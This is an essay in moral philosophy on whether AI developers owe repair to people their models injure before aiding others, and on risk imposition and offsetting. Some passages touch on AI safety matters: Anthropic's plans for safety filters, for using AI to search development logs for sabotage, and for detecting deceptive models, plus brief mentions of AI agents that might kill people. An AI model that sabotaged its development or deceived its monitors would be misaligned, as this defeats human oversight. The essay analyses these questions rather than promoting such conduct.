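Two legal philosophers, John Gardner and Joseph Raz, developed an explanation that is not among Douglas's six. On their *continuity thesis*, the reasons against injuring someone persist after the injury as reasons to repair it. Boonzaier (2020), in *Duties in Tort Law and its Theory*, illustrates this with a lecturer who has to be in London by 14:00 and misses the 12:15 bus. The lecturer's reason for catching that bus is now a reason to catch the 12:30, even if it will arrive late, because missing a few minutes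 of the lecture is better than missing all of it. In Gardner's example, a parent promises to take the children to the beach but has to deal with an emergency instead. The parent should then take them the next day or, if that is impossible, do the next best thing, such as taking them to the cinema.

In the same way, a driver has reason not to break a cyclist's leg because it matters that the cyclist can walk, work and live without pain. These things still matter after a crash, and the driver can partly protect them by paying for treatment. If the injury ended the driver's reason, people could escape their reasons just by ignoring them. Boonzaier also concludes that the duty of repair doesn't depend on fault, since careful drivers have the same reason not to break anyone's leg. The law may have further grounds for requiring fault before making anyone pay.

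Some critics object that the thesis would require too much repair. Emmanuel Voyiakis cites an English case in which a builder agreed to make a swimming pool 7 feet 6 inches deep but made it only 6 feet 9 inches. The pool was just as useful and worth just as much. If the builder's original reason survived, it seems that he should have dug up the pool and started again, or paid someone else to do it. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, instead awarded the owner less than the cost of rebuilding. Boonzaier replies that a reason can survive without being decisive. Replacing a finished pool costs far more than digging it to the right depth initially, so the builder's original reason may not be strong enough to require a replacement.

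Diego Papayannis offers a harder example. Alexandros, who is very poor, leans on Olympia's Rolls-Royce and scratches it. He could easily have kept off the car, but repairing it would cost nine months' salary. Boonzaier again replies that repairing the car is a different action from keeping off it, and a more burdensome one. But he adds, following Voyiakis, that whether someone should bear a burden also depends on how easily they could have avoided it, which counts against excusing Alexandros. The size of the victims' claims would therefore be a poor excuse for a developer that skipped a cheap safety test.

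Another critic, the legal theorist Stephen Smith, argues that the thesis makes the wrongdoing irrelevant, since the wrongdoer only has to ask, as before, how best to comply with the original duty. People could then choose between keeping the duty and paying damages. Boonzaier answers that payment almost never satisfies the original reason in full. The cyclist still spent weeks in pain, so paying afterwards is a poor substitute for driving carefully. A wrongdoer may also acquire new reasons. The parent who broke the promise may need to win back the children's trust, which wasn't in question before.

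*Neglecting Others and Making It Up to Them* (Fornaroli 2023) raises a deeper objection. Fornaroli argues that a promise to take children to the beach is unusual because it commits the parent to doing something good for them, which the parent can still do later. By contrast, a driver's duty to take care when passing another car on a certain morning ends once the two cars crash. Oedipus could spend his life atoning for killing his father, but nothing he did would count as a late or partial way of not killing him.

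The cyclist's interest in being able to walk was one of the main reasons for driving carefully, and the cyclist still has that interest after the crash. This seems enough to explain why the driver should pay for treatment, even though Fornaroli is right that nobody can go back and drive carefully.

It doesn't yet explain why Anne should help Ben before Claire. Ben still has his need after the collision, but Claire has the same need. Hurting Ben was worse than failing to help Claire because Anne was the one who hurt him, and she can't change that now. Douglas's objection to the third ground therefore applies here too. The part of the original reason that Anne can still act on may be no stronger than her reason to help Claire.

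The objection is weaker while the injury is still getting worse. Suppose a cook realises he has served a guest poisonous mushrooms. He has only one dose of the antidote, and a stranger who picked and ate the same kind of mushroom needs it too. If the guest dies, the cook will have killed someone. If the stranger dies, he will have failed to save someone, which most people think is less serious. He can still avoid killing anyone, so his duty not to harm gives him a reason to treat the guest first.

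### When failing to help also creates strict duties

The argument for repairing harm first has so far depended on the claim that harming people creates strict duties afterward, while failing to help them does not. There are two reasons to doubt this claim.

Fornaroli gives an account of corrective duties, the duties to make up for wronging someone. On this account, people wrong others when they fail to treat them as moral equals whose standing strictly limits how they may be treated. They must correct this neglect, typically by apologising. Paying for the damage is usually a separate matter of distributive justice, which concerns how society should share benefits and burdens. In an example Fornaroli borrows, a careless driver hits Mick Jagger, wrecks his Rolls-Royce and forces him to cancel a tour, at a cost of about £2.5 million. If the driver had hit Jagger's distant cousin Roy, a pensioner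 whose old car was about to be scrapped, the bill would have been tiny but the driver would have been just as careless.

Fornaroli accepts that a driver who narrowly misses someone may owe an apology even though nobody was hurt. A developer that recklessly released a dangerous chatbot might likewise owe something to users it didn't harm. But Fornaroli doesn't always separate correction from payment. A company that breaks safety rules to save money puts its profit above other people's lives, so if there is an accident, showing the victims respect may require giving them all the money it saved.

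Fornaroli's examples mostly involve people who endanger or deceive others. But a bystander who walks past a drowning child to avoid getting wet also fails to treat the child's standing as a limit on what they may do. If neglect is what creates corrective duties, it's hard to see why the bystander's neglect wouldn't create one. The bystander would then have something to make up for, even though they never harmed the child.

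The other reason is that the duty to help is less demanding than the duty not to harm. Burri and Christie (2019) argue for this in *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities*, a reply to Barry and Øverland, by comparing two cases in which a mudslide could kill two villagers. In the first, a bystander could run to the village and warn them. The bystander must do so even if it means missing a film, but need not risk being buried alive. In the second, the villagers are safe unless the bystander crosses a passage, which would set off the mudslide. The bystander may not cross it even to escape a murderer.

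Burri and Christie accept this, but they distinguish how demanding a duty is from how *enforceable* it is. A duty's enforceability is how much harm others may impose on someone who culpably fails in it, in order to protect what the duty was meant to protect. Most philosophers think duties to help are also less enforceable, but on Burri and Christie's *Symmetry View*, the two kinds of duty are equally enforceable when the same thing is at stake. If others may use lethal force to stop the bystander from crossing, they may also use it on a bystander who refuses to give the warning because of a film, provided that nothing less would save the villagers and the force is proportionate.

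There is a good argument for this, though it sounds harsh. Duties to help are limited so that people can run their own lives. The bystander had that freedom and could have kept it by giving up one film. Barry and Øverland themselves say that someone who refuses an easy rescue may have to sacrifice much more if the rescue later becomes harder, though they state their principle about force only for people who contribute to harm. The philosopher Victor Tadros worries that people's control over their own lives would be too fragile if understandable failures to help could make them liable to be killed. Burri and Christie reply that their view applies only to people without an excuse, and that a genuine difficulty is an excuse.

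The Symmetry View doesn't give Claire as strong a claim on Anne as Ben has, because Anne has not yet failed in any duty to Claire. It also concerns what others may do while the villagers can still be saved, and leaves open what the bystander owes their families if they die. But it shows that some duties to help can become as strict as duties of repair. For example, a developer might learn that a rival's model gives out working instructions for a toxin, and keep quiet because the rival's embarrassment would be good for business. If an early warning would have been enough, but only an expensive public campaign would work now, the developer may have to pay for the campaign. It could not refuse on the grounds that the people at risk are strangers and its own injured users come first.

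### From persons to states

Even if Anne should help Ben first, it doesn't follow that an institution should do the same. Douglas considers a second principle, that a society's institutions as a whole should repair the harm they have wrongfully caused before helping others in a similar position. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has explicitly defended this view. In health care, it could mean treating patients whose illness the institutions caused before other patients who are just as ill.

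Douglas gives the example of Smith and Jones, who belong to a minority that their country used to exclude from the ordinary property market. Smith had to live on contaminated land, and the toxin gave him recurrent headaches. Jones has the same headaches because of an inherited mutation. Both receive treatment that helps a little. The government then decides to put victims of institutional injustice first, so Smith gets a complete cure and Jones loses his treatment. This seems unfair to Jones, who had no more control over the cause of his headaches than Smith did.

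When individuals put repair first, public institutions can look after the people those individuals pass over, but individuals are much less able to make up for a state that puts repair first. Many people also think that states, unlike Anne, have a special responsibility to share burdens fairly.

Douglas finds no good way to derive the principle about institutions from the one about persons. It would follow if institutions had to obey the nearest equivalent of every personal principle, but there is little reason to think they do. John Rawls, for instance, held that a society's institutions should do as much as they can for the worst off, within certain limits, so that individuals are free to pursue their own ends. The principle about institutions would also follow if it had the same grounds as the one about persons. But Douglas thinks only the argument from agency might support the principle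 about persons, and a collection of laws, courts and ministries may not be an agent. Even if it is, hardly anyone values its agency for its own sake.

The second principle might be a basic moral truth. Douglas is cautious about relying on intuition here, because children learn about personal conduct by watching how people react to it but get far less practice judging institutions.

Osben (2023), in *Social Justice and Wrongful Harm*, takes the opposite view and compares two men who have been out of work for a long time. Jack came to Britain from a Commonwealth country as a baby, and the government destroyed the records that would have proved his right to stay, then wrongly treated him as an illegal immigrant. John has a severe chronic illness. Osben argues that the state may owe Jack more than John, but only if both are above a minimum level of well-being. Below that level, everyone has an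 equal claim to be brought up to it.

Two more pairs of cases support the limit. In the first, lightning burns down Alex's home, and a gas explosion destroys Sam's because the council neglected its safety checks. Both men are homeless, and the council should house both. If it has only one home to offer, it should draw lots. In the second pair, a police officer reading a text message while cycling runs into a pedestrian and breaks her phone. At the same moment, the wind knocks over another pedestrian and breaks hers. Neither woman is in need. Most people would say the state should replace the first phone but not the second.

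Above the minimum, repairing harm doesn't take absolute priority over helping others. If a hurricane took half the wealth of 90% of the population and left them just above the minimum, and careless rescue workers flooded the homes of the other 10%, who lost a tenth of their wealth but remained comfortable, Osben thinks the hurricane victims should probably come first. Keeping people at the minimum does take absolute priority, so a state would have to keep everyone at or just above it rather than adopt a policy that left 5% of people slightly below it but made most of the rest three times as well off. Osben accepts this drawback for now.

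On this view, what the government should do for Smith and Jones depends on how bad the headaches are. If they push both men below the minimum, the men have equal claims. If not, Smith may come first. Osben also counts many of the state's failures to help, such as failing to provide a decent school, as wrongful harm. So if the state owed Jones the treatment it took away, it has wronged him too.

Osben gives two arguments for putting repair first, both based on respect. The first is that people who wrong others must apologise to assure them of their respect, and that an apology is insincere if the wrongdoer could easily compensate the victim but refuses. This is partly a reply to Douglas's third cyclist case, in which Anne apologises to Ben but helps Claire. The reply works well against someone who apologises and keeps the money, but it is less convincing against Anne, who can help only one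 person and chooses someone who needs help just as much. If she could go back for Ben afterwards and didn't bother, he would have good reason to doubt her apology. The argument therefore supports the duty to compensate more than it supports the claim that compensation must come first.

Osben's second argument is that harm can keep growing after the act that caused it. The pedestrian with the broken phone might miss a call from the job centre, lose her benefits, fall behind with the rent and end up homeless. The officer could prevent all this by paying for a new phone that morning. If the state refuses to pay, it lets its own earlier wrong keep harming her. Harm from bad luck can grow in the same way, but then the state isn't the one harming her.

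This second argument is stronger because it relies on the duty not to harm rather than on how anyone feels about the past. Like the case of the cook and the antidote, it applies while there is still harm to prevent. It also avoids Douglas's doubts about agency, since a state doesn't have to value its own agency to have a reason to stop harming people. The argument doesn't fully answer Jones's complaint, since his headaches hurt as much as Smith's, but Osben's minimum would protect him if they were severe enough.

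### Which grounds apply to a company

Rawls describes a division of labour between a society's basic institutions and the rules for "individuals and associations". A company is an association, so if Rawls is right, a developer may attend to the people it has injured while public institutions look after everyone else.

This weakens the fairness objection for companies. If a developer pays for the treatment of a user it injured, someone who suffered the same injury in a fall can still turn to public health care or disability benefits. The objection is somewhat stronger in countries that provide little of either, though even there the main complaint would be against the state.

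What a company owes for past harm is also separate from what the people who run it owe. Douglas imagines someone who hurt a country's citizens through their influence over its institutions, and who can now reform another country's institutions, which have hurt different people. The personal principle seems to imply that this person should use the second country's institutions to help their own earlier victims. Similarly, an executive who had injured customers at one AI company might move to another and spend the new company's money on the old company's customers. Douglas avoids this result by excluding the design and running of institutions from the personal principle. The same exclusion makes sense for executives, who should see that each company makes up for the harm it has done.

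The argument from agency doesn't apply well to companies. They make plans, sign contracts and change course when they get things wrong, so they have a better claim to be agents than a collection of laws does, although Douglas notes that this is controversial. But Honoré argued that people would lose their identity if they didn't own the results of their acts, and it is hard to see why anyone should mind if a company lost its identity. Honoré's other argument, that those who take the profits of an activity should also bear its losses, fits companies very well. It supports a duty to pay, but it doesn't show that payment should come before aid.

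The argument that putting repair first limits what morality demands fits AI companies even less well. A chatbot's users may live anywhere, and a company has no remorse to make the effort easier. Finding victims and checking their claims may well cost it more than donating to charity. A company also has no life of its own for demanding duties to take over, though its staff and shareholders do. The usual reason for keeping duties of aid modest is therefore weaker for a rich company than for a person, which narrows the gap in priority between repair and aid.

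The deterrence argument for repair, however, is stronger for a company than for a person. Douglas objected that a duty to help either the victim or someone else in the same position would deter people just as well, provided both options were equally burdensome. The options would seldom be equally burdensome for a company. If it could choose whom to help, it would probably pick people it would get good publicity for helping, and it might have spent the money on them anyway. Strangers would also be unlikely to demand payment, since none of them could say that the company had to choose them. A duty to pay victims is harder to avoid because a victim knows what happened and has a strong motive to insist on payment.

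The grounds that concern attitudes can apply to a company even though it has no feelings. Fornaroli judges whether people have shown enough concern for others mainly by what they did, not by their state of mind, and a company's conduct can show neglect in this sense. An injured user who still depends on the product, or whose children use it, also has good reason to want an assurance that the company takes their safety seriously. Osben's point about sincere apologies applies especially strongly here. Anne could help only one person, but a developer that can afford both to compensate its victims and to fund other good work doesn't have that excuse for apologizing without paying.

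The continuity thesis applies to companies as well as drivers. If a developer had reason not to injure a user because the injury would stop them working, it still has that reason when the user needs rehabilitation. Whether this reason is stronger than its reason to help an equally injured stranger depends largely, for a company as for Anne, on whether the harm is still growing. The data labeller with post-traumatic stress disorder may lose her job, then her home, if nobody pays for treatment. If the developer is responsible for her disorder, it would harm her further by making her wait, so it should pay for her treatment before it helps a stranger with the same illness. A novelist whose book a developer used without permission may have an equally valid claim to a fee. But if the loss is no longer growing and the novelist doesn't urgently need the money, the developer has less reason to pay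 the fee before helping someone else, though it would still owe the fee afterwards.

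## Whether preventing AI catastrophe is beneficence or a duty not to harm

The arguments for putting repair before aid apply to reducing catastrophic risk only if that work is also a form of aid, and that depends largely on who creates the risk.

### Three kinds of safety work

A developer can work on the safety of its own models, on a risk that it and its competitors create together, or on protecting people from dangers that others create.

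Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes measures to reduce catastrophic risk from the company's own models. For models that could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon, the company plans to maintain filters that block dangerous requests, reward people who find ways around the filters, and guard the models against theft. If an attacker used one of its models, Anthropic would have contributed to the attack, so these measures fall under its duty not to harm.

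The same duty covers work on future models. For example, once its models can dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic plans to log every critical step in developing its AI and use AI to search the logs for signs of sabotage or faulty training. A future model is dangerous only if someone builds it, so the company could meet its duty without any safety research by not building the model. If it does build the model, the duty requires safety research, just as a company that puts up scaffolding must also put up safety nets.

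Some of this research also helps strangers. If a developer publishes a way to detect deceptive models and its competitors adopt it, the competitors' users are safer too. The developer may have needed the method for its own models, but publishing it, which gives up an advantage, is beneficence.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several developers create a risk together. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist call this the problem of many hands and illustrate it with climate change. Suppose four AI developers each create a 0.25% chance of catastrophe in a given year, about 1% in total, and each ought to halve its share. A developer that does so alone lowers the total only to about 0.875%, but it has met its duty not to harm, because that duty applies to its own contribution, as it did for each of the ten people who poisoned the river. If the developer also pays for a competitor's safety tests,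 that is beneficence.

Companies' shares of the risk are not always separate. If one company's early release pushes the others to cut their testing, it has also added to the risk from their models, and agreeing on a slower pace would be a way to avoid causing harm. Anthropic makes a conditional promise to slow down. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it can do so.

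In *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, Lichtenberg (2010) considers an argument that this sort of restraint achieves little. Giving $100 to Oxfam will probably help someone, while cutting $100 worth of carbon emissions may prevent no harm. By the same reasoning, a developer might do more good by funding pandemic defences than by delaying a model for a month. Lichtenberg notes that the effects of both giving and restraint are hard to establish, and that taking part in a harmful practice might be wrong even if one's own part makes no difference. A leading developer's restraint is also more likely to make a difference than one person's cut in emissions.

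Protecting people against dangers that others create is the clearest case of beneficence. An example is the grants for work on engineered pandemics that Zaremba announced as part of the OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme. Such a pandemic could begin with a competitor's model or without any AI, and a charity with no connection to AI could fund the same work for the same reasons. To the extent that OpenAI's own models add to the danger, the grants also serve the company's duty not to harm. The rest of the work they fund is aid, so the arguments for putting repair before aid apply to it.

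### Whether a risk wrongs anyone if nothing happens

A developer that risks other people's lives may breach a duty even if nobody is hurt. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single heavy transport crosses it, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing without the work. The transport crosses safely. If only actual results mattered, the engineer would have done the right thing. Most people would disagree, and Hansson adds that judging actions only by their results could hardly guide anyone, because people have to decide before they know the results.

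This suggests that the engineer acted wrongly, but it doesn't show how the decision wronged the people on the bridge. In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) argues that imposing a risk can set back a person's interest in autonomy even if it causes no injury, because autonomy depends on having enough acceptable options. He compares it to laying a trap where someone might walk. They may never step in it, but they have lost a safe route. Not every risk has this effect, since a trap in a remote forest takes nothing away from someone who lives in a city.

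In a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, Sebok objects that this is only a metaphor, since some people exposed to a risk have just as many choices as before. The metaphor also fits an AI catastrophe awkwardly, because a walker can go around a trap but nobody could avoid a disaster that affected everyone. Still, people lose some control over their lives when a company decides how much danger they will all live with, whether or not the disaster happens.

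Some philosophers think that imposing a risk on someone wrongs them even if no harm results, while others think that it only risks wronging them. Byrne (2022), in *Increasing the risk that someone will die*, doubts that much depends on which view is right. Either way, Byrne says, nobody owes compensation for a risk that causes no harm, because there is nothing to compensate for.

A developer that builds the hazard it studies can meet its duty not to harm only by acting beforehand. If it runs an unjustified 1% risk of human extinction, it will owe no compensation for the risk if extinction doesn't happen, and nobody will be left to compensate if it does.

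### When a company may expose people to risk

If people had an absolute right not to be put at risk, nobody could drive a car without violating it. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines two ways around it. One is to set a threshold below which a risk violates no right. The other is to let people override the right but require them to compensate for every infringement. Holm finds serious practical problems with both. Hansson, drawing on Robert Nozick, explains why a threshold is hard to justify. People who think stealing even a penny violates a right make no exception for small harms, so they have no obvious reason to make one for small risks.

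Hansson also proposes a right that others can override only under certain conditions. It isn't enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks, because a polluting factory might make Sweden richer while people living near the factory bear all the health risk and receive little of the money. But if every risk had to benefit each person exposed to it, all traffic would have to stop, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey.

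But people can exchange risks. Someone might be put at risk by a nearby factory whose product they never buy, and buy another product from a factory that puts other people at risk. Hansson therefore allows a risk if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. If the system didn't have to be equitable, this rule would allow one class to do all the dangerous work and be barely better off than it would be outside society.

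Anthropic promises to explain in regular reports whether its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. This is close to the test of total benefits that Hansson rejects. To pass Hansson's test, the company would also have to justify exposing a farmer who will never use Claude to the risk. The farmer might gain from cheaper medicines or better weather forecasts, but the company would need to show that these gains were a fair share of the benefits.

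A fair share plausibly includes compensation for anyone who gets hurt. Endörfer, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, thinks that banning highly beneficial but risky activities is often indefensible, and that any compromise will likely have to require compensation for the resulting harm. This supports the repair-first claim without comparing repair with aid. If a developer may expose users to a risk only on condition that it compensates those it injures, it loses that permission when it refuses to pay. It should pay before it exposes more people to the same danger, though it can continue safety research in the meantime.

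Compensation cannot make every risk acceptable. Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, explores two versions of a stricter principle. The first version makes it wrong to impose a risk of harm that is irreparable in principle because a whole kind of thing would be lost for good. The second makes it wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. Human extinction would fall under the first version, and a severe engineered pandemic probably under the second. If the principle applied to even the smallest risks, it might forbid nearly all advanced AI development and much other research. A defender would have to say how likely the harm must be before imposing the risk is wrong, which brings back the problem of thresholds.

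Hansson accepts weighing risks against expected benefits for common accidents, where good and bad luck even out over many cases. If making seat belts compulsory cuts a region's expected traffic deaths from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 more people will survive each year. Luck doesn't even out for a nuclear war or a threat to all human life. A company that takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction can't make up for a bad result over the next 999 attempts. This is a problem for a developer who argues that a tiny risk of disaster is worth taking if the expected benefits are large enough.

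### Not harming compared with repairing

When a developer created the hazard itself, its duty not to harm and its competing duty to repair both come from its own conduct. The duty not to harm seems at least as strict, since nobody may break a cyclist's leg just because they are willing to pay the hospital bill. The continuity thesis, on which repair satisfies the reasons for the original duty only late and in part, supports the same ranking.

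A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in its current model should therefore not leave the fault in place while it settles last year's claims, so the payment-first reading fails in this case. But the fault does not excuse leaving the victims unpaid. A driver who has £500, bad brakes and a debt to an injured cyclist should pay the cyclist and leave the car at home. Similarly, a developer that can't afford both repairs and compensation can usually withdraw the model, which deals with the danger and leaves the money for the victims. The two duties generally conflict only when withdrawing the model would not remove the danger, perhaps because thieves have copied it, or would create a new one, perhaps because hospitals rely on it.

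Making its own models safe doesn't reduce what a developer owes the people it has already harmed, just as a driver who has injured a cyclist doesn't owe the cyclist less each time he stops at a red light. This is true even if the safety work is difficult and expensive, because the developer chose to build something that needed it.

Preventing future wrongs can come before repairing past ones. Suppose copies of a model are already circulating and the developer has $10 million, which it can use either to compensate 100 people the model has injured or to distribute a fix that will save 100 others from the same injury. If it pays compensation first, 200 people will suffer the injury and half of them will be compensated. If it distributes the fix first, only 100 will suffer the injury, and it can still compensate them later. It should usually distribute the fix first, unless the people already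 injured will get much worse while they wait.

If the 100 injured people should come first, it must be because the developer already owes them something. Knowing who they are isn't a good enough reason, though some people may feel that known victims matter more than unknown ones. Hansson compares two chemicals that each cause cancer in five out of 1,000 people exposed. One causes a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify the victims. The other raises the number of leukaemia cases from ten to fifteen, and nobody can tell which five it caused. The suffering is about the same, but societies tend to spend far more on people they can identify, and Hansson thinks this difference in treatment is hard to defend.

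A more serious objection is that withholding compensation may itself be a wrong. The developer would then wrong some people now in order to wrong fewer later, and those it refuses could complain that its recklessness has harmed them twice. Hansson describes a gas leak at a factory where only one person can do the repair. If sent in, he would have a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, so about ten would probably die. Sending in the repairman minimises expected deaths, but Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

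A developer would place a similar burden on one person if it denied an injured user urgent treatment in order to reduce a tiny risk to each of 100 million others. The objection is much weaker if the user only has to wait a few months for money they don't urgently need.

Whether prevention counts as aid or as avoiding harm may matter less for very large disasters. Lichtenberg argues that someone who has pushed a child into a pond has an additional reason to pull the child out, beyond the one any bystander has. But this doesn't show how strong the additional reason is, and it may add little when the bystander's reason is already very strong. If a developer could prevent a pandemic that would kill millions, it would have an overwhelming reason to do so even if its own models had not contributed to the risk.

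### The argument from less careful rivals

A developer may reply that its participation makes the world safer, because less careful rivals would build the same systems anyway. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In July 2026 the company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

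Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10% without the careful developer. By sharing its research and setting an example, the developer cuts the risk from its rivals' models to 5%, while its own models add 3%, for a total of 8%. If these figures are right, taking part benefits everyone, not only the developer's customers, because it lowers each person's risk of dying in a global catastrophe. The Swedish factory, by contrast, put its neighbours at risk for other people's gain. This is a strong argument, and Hansson's concern for each exposed person seems to support it.

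But nobody knows the real figures, and the result is sensitive to them. If the developer's releases also made its rivals hurry, so that the risk from their models fell only to 8%, the total would rise to 11%. The developer also has a financial interest in believing the more favourable figures.

Anthropic has some safeguards against this. It uses the term *marginal risk analysis* for an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively low given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If the industry's overall risk is high and the company relies partly on such an analysis to justify going ahead, it must compare its precautions with its competitors' and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. These requirements make the reasoning easier to criticise, but external review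 is compulsory only in some cases, so the company may still be judging its own case.

Another problem is that every developer can make the same argument about the others. Four companies could all go ahead because each expects the other three to, even if all four would rather stop. Anthropic hopes its conditional promises will help avoid such a race. It also promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. This fits its argument, because a company with a secure lead cannot claim that a rival would immediately take its place.

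Lowering the total risk may also not justify a developer in creating a new risk of its own. Byrne imagines that Gunslinger is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and an eight-chamber revolver. Annie swaps the revolver for one with six chambers. This raises Ben's risk of dying from four in eight to four in six, but there is no risk that Annie will kill him, because Gunslinger fires the gun. Byrne thinks offsetting makes an important moral difference when someone creates a risk like Annie's, but not when they risk killing someone themselves. If so, the argument from rivals may work better for a developer whose model a terrorist might misuse than for one whose own AI agents might kill people, assuming the agents' actions count as the developer's.

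Companies may also have made promises that the argument would lead them to break. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had previously committed to doing on its own some of what it now recommends for the whole industry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Ross would have allowed the company to break a promise if doing so prevented a much greater harm. But the company might still owe an explanation, and perhaps more, to someone who took a job there because of the promise.

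Even if the argument from rivals succeeds, it doesn't refute the repair-first claim. A developer that is right to take part may still owe something to the people its models injure, just as Susan may owe Sally. If the developer says its participation benefits people whom its rivals would otherwise endanger, it is describing a form of aid. The people its models injure can then ask why that aid should come before what the developer owes them.

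## Whether safety spending can count as repair

A developer might argue that safety work does not compete with repair for its money, because safety work also counts toward what it owes. On this view, a company that prevents much more harm than it has caused owes nothing further. The separate-accounts reading of the repair-first claim implies instead that good done elsewhere does not reduce what the company owes.

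### The offsetting argument

Most philosophical work on offsetting concerns greenhouse gases. Someone who takes a flight can pay for trees that absorb as much carbon dioxide as the flight emits, and many people think this makes the flight acceptable. Foerster (2019), in *Moral offsetting*, asks whether offsetting could make other bad actions acceptable too, as when a meat eater donates to an animal welfare charity.

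Suppose the developer whose chatbot reinforced a man's suicidal thinking was at fault for his injuries, and that it also funds a programme against engineered pandemics. The argument that the programme settles the debt runs as follows:

1. The developer has caused a certain amount of harm.
2. Its programme lowers expected harm by more than that amount.
3. What the developer owes for harm depends only on the net effect of everything it has done.
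4. Therefore, the developer owes nothing more.

The second premise could easily be true. If a pandemic would kill 100 million people, a programme that reduces its probability by one in a million saves 100 lives in expectation. Nobody could check whether the probability had fallen by that much, so a company could easily overestimate its programme's effect, but an accurate calculation may well still come out in the company's favour.

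The third premise is much more doubtful. According to *Carbon Offsetting*, an article in the journal Ethics, Policy and Environment, an influential defence of carbon offsets rests on two similar claims: that emitting and offsetting has the same net result as not emitting, and that only the net result matters morally. The article rejects both claims but still recommends that people offset whatever they emit.

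Consequentialists judge actions only by their results, but they need not accept the third premise. As John, Askell and Wilkinson point out in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, people can usually do the good deed without the bad one. The developer could have funded the programme and also made the chatbot safe. Compared with doing both, the developer made the world worse by the full amount of the man's injury, however many lives the programme saves.

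The developer may answer that it could afford the programme only because it sold the chatbot. John and colleagues discuss a similar exception, a traveller whose business trip earns the money for the offset. They think such cases are rare, and that the traveller is choosing the lesser evil rather than offsetting. The exception matters more for AI companies, which may get most of their money from the products that injure people. But the developer didn't need the chatbot to encourage suicide in order to sell it. It could have added better safeguards and still funded the programme, unless the safeguards would have cost so much that no money was left.

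A consequentialist would also have little reason to accept that a developer can settle what it owes by doing enough good. If only results matter, a developer that has done more good than harm still has to spend its next dollar wherever it will do the most good, and that might be on the injured man's treatment.

### Who benefits from an offset

John and colleagues classify offsets by whom they help and how. In their example, Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot. If he catches it in time, he *prevents* the harm. If it breaks her foot and he pays her hospital bills, he *compensates* her. Donating instead to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet would be an *on-target* offset, because it spares other people a similar injury. A donation to UNICEF would be *off-target*, because it helps other people in a different way.

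The developer would have prevented the harm by blocking the chatbot's replies before the man read them, and would compensate him by paying for his treatment. Making the chatbot safer for other suicidal users is an on-target offset. The pandemic programme is off-target, which makes it the least like repair of the four responses. John and colleagues know of no off-target act that people ordinarily call offsetting.

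They doubt that similarity matters in itself. But they think people who have caused a certain kind of harm should show that they oppose it, partly because this encourages others to take that harm seriously, and that preventing similar harm is a good way to show it. This gives the developer a reason to protect other users in crisis before working on pandemic prevention, but the man still has to pay for his own treatment.

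The developer could point out that the programme also protects the man, who might otherwise die in a pandemic. If it lowers the risk of death by one in a million for each of 8 billion people, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, but the man's share of that benefit is a one-in-a-million chance of being saved. He could reasonably refuse to accept that in place of payment for his hospital bills, since everyone else gets the same benefit without having been injured.

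In unusual cases, a wrongdoer can settle a debt to a victim by helping someone else. John and colleagues cite an argument by Victor Tadros about two wrongdoers who can each compensate the other's victim more efficiently than their own. For example, a Brazilian developer might have injured a user in Japan, and a Japanese developer a user in Brazil, when each could arrange care more cheaply at home. Tadros thinks morality could require them to swap. The swap settles both debts because both victims still receive what they are owed. A pandemic programme doesn't involve a swap, because nobody else takes over the payments to the injured man.

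### When a risk and a protection belong together

Offsetting looks more promising before anyone is hurt. Barry and Cullity (2021) consider someone who performs two actions, one that would impose too much risk on its own and another that lowers risk by the same amount. They ask when the two actions together are permissible.

Their main example involves a town whose motor boats discharge a toxin into the river, endangering people downstream. Meg goes boating but runs an extractor that removes as much toxin as her boat adds. Barry and Cullity's later article, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, explains that the risk an action imposes depends on people's *prospects*, meaning the possible outcomes, the harm in each, and the probability of each. Meg leaves everyone's prospects unchanged, so she imposes no risk.

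Barry and Cullity's test, the Principle of Aggregate Risk-Imposition, requires that a pair of actions not impose excessive risk compared with any of several baselines, as Berkey explains in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*. The *Standard Baseline* is the risk people would face if the agent did neither action, and Meg passes this comparison.

The *Moralized Baseline* stops people from counting protection they already owed as repair. Suppose people downstream pay a man to remove 100 units of toxin from a river, and he does, but he then releases another 100 while boating. The river is no dirtier than before, but he has deprived them of the cleaner river they paid for.

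Under the *Attributional Baseline*, people can't take credit for preventing someone else's pollution. If a neighbour pays Ned to cancel a boating trip, the neighbour may not then make an equally polluting trip in his place. A fourth baseline combines these three for cases with more than one of these features.

The comparisons also apply to each group of people separately. Greg pollutes the same river as Meg but runs his extractor in another. The total amount of toxin stays the same, but the people on the first river are in more danger, and Greg can't easily justify that by pointing to people he has made safer elsewhere.

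A developer that offsets the risk from its chatbot with pandemic work is in Greg's position. Suppose the chatbot raises the risk of death by 100 in a million for each of a million users in crisis, while the pandemic programme lowers everyone's risk by one in a million. In expectation, the chatbot would cause 100 deaths and the programme would prevent about 8,000. But each user in crisis would still face an extra risk of 99 in a million, so the developer would fail the test.

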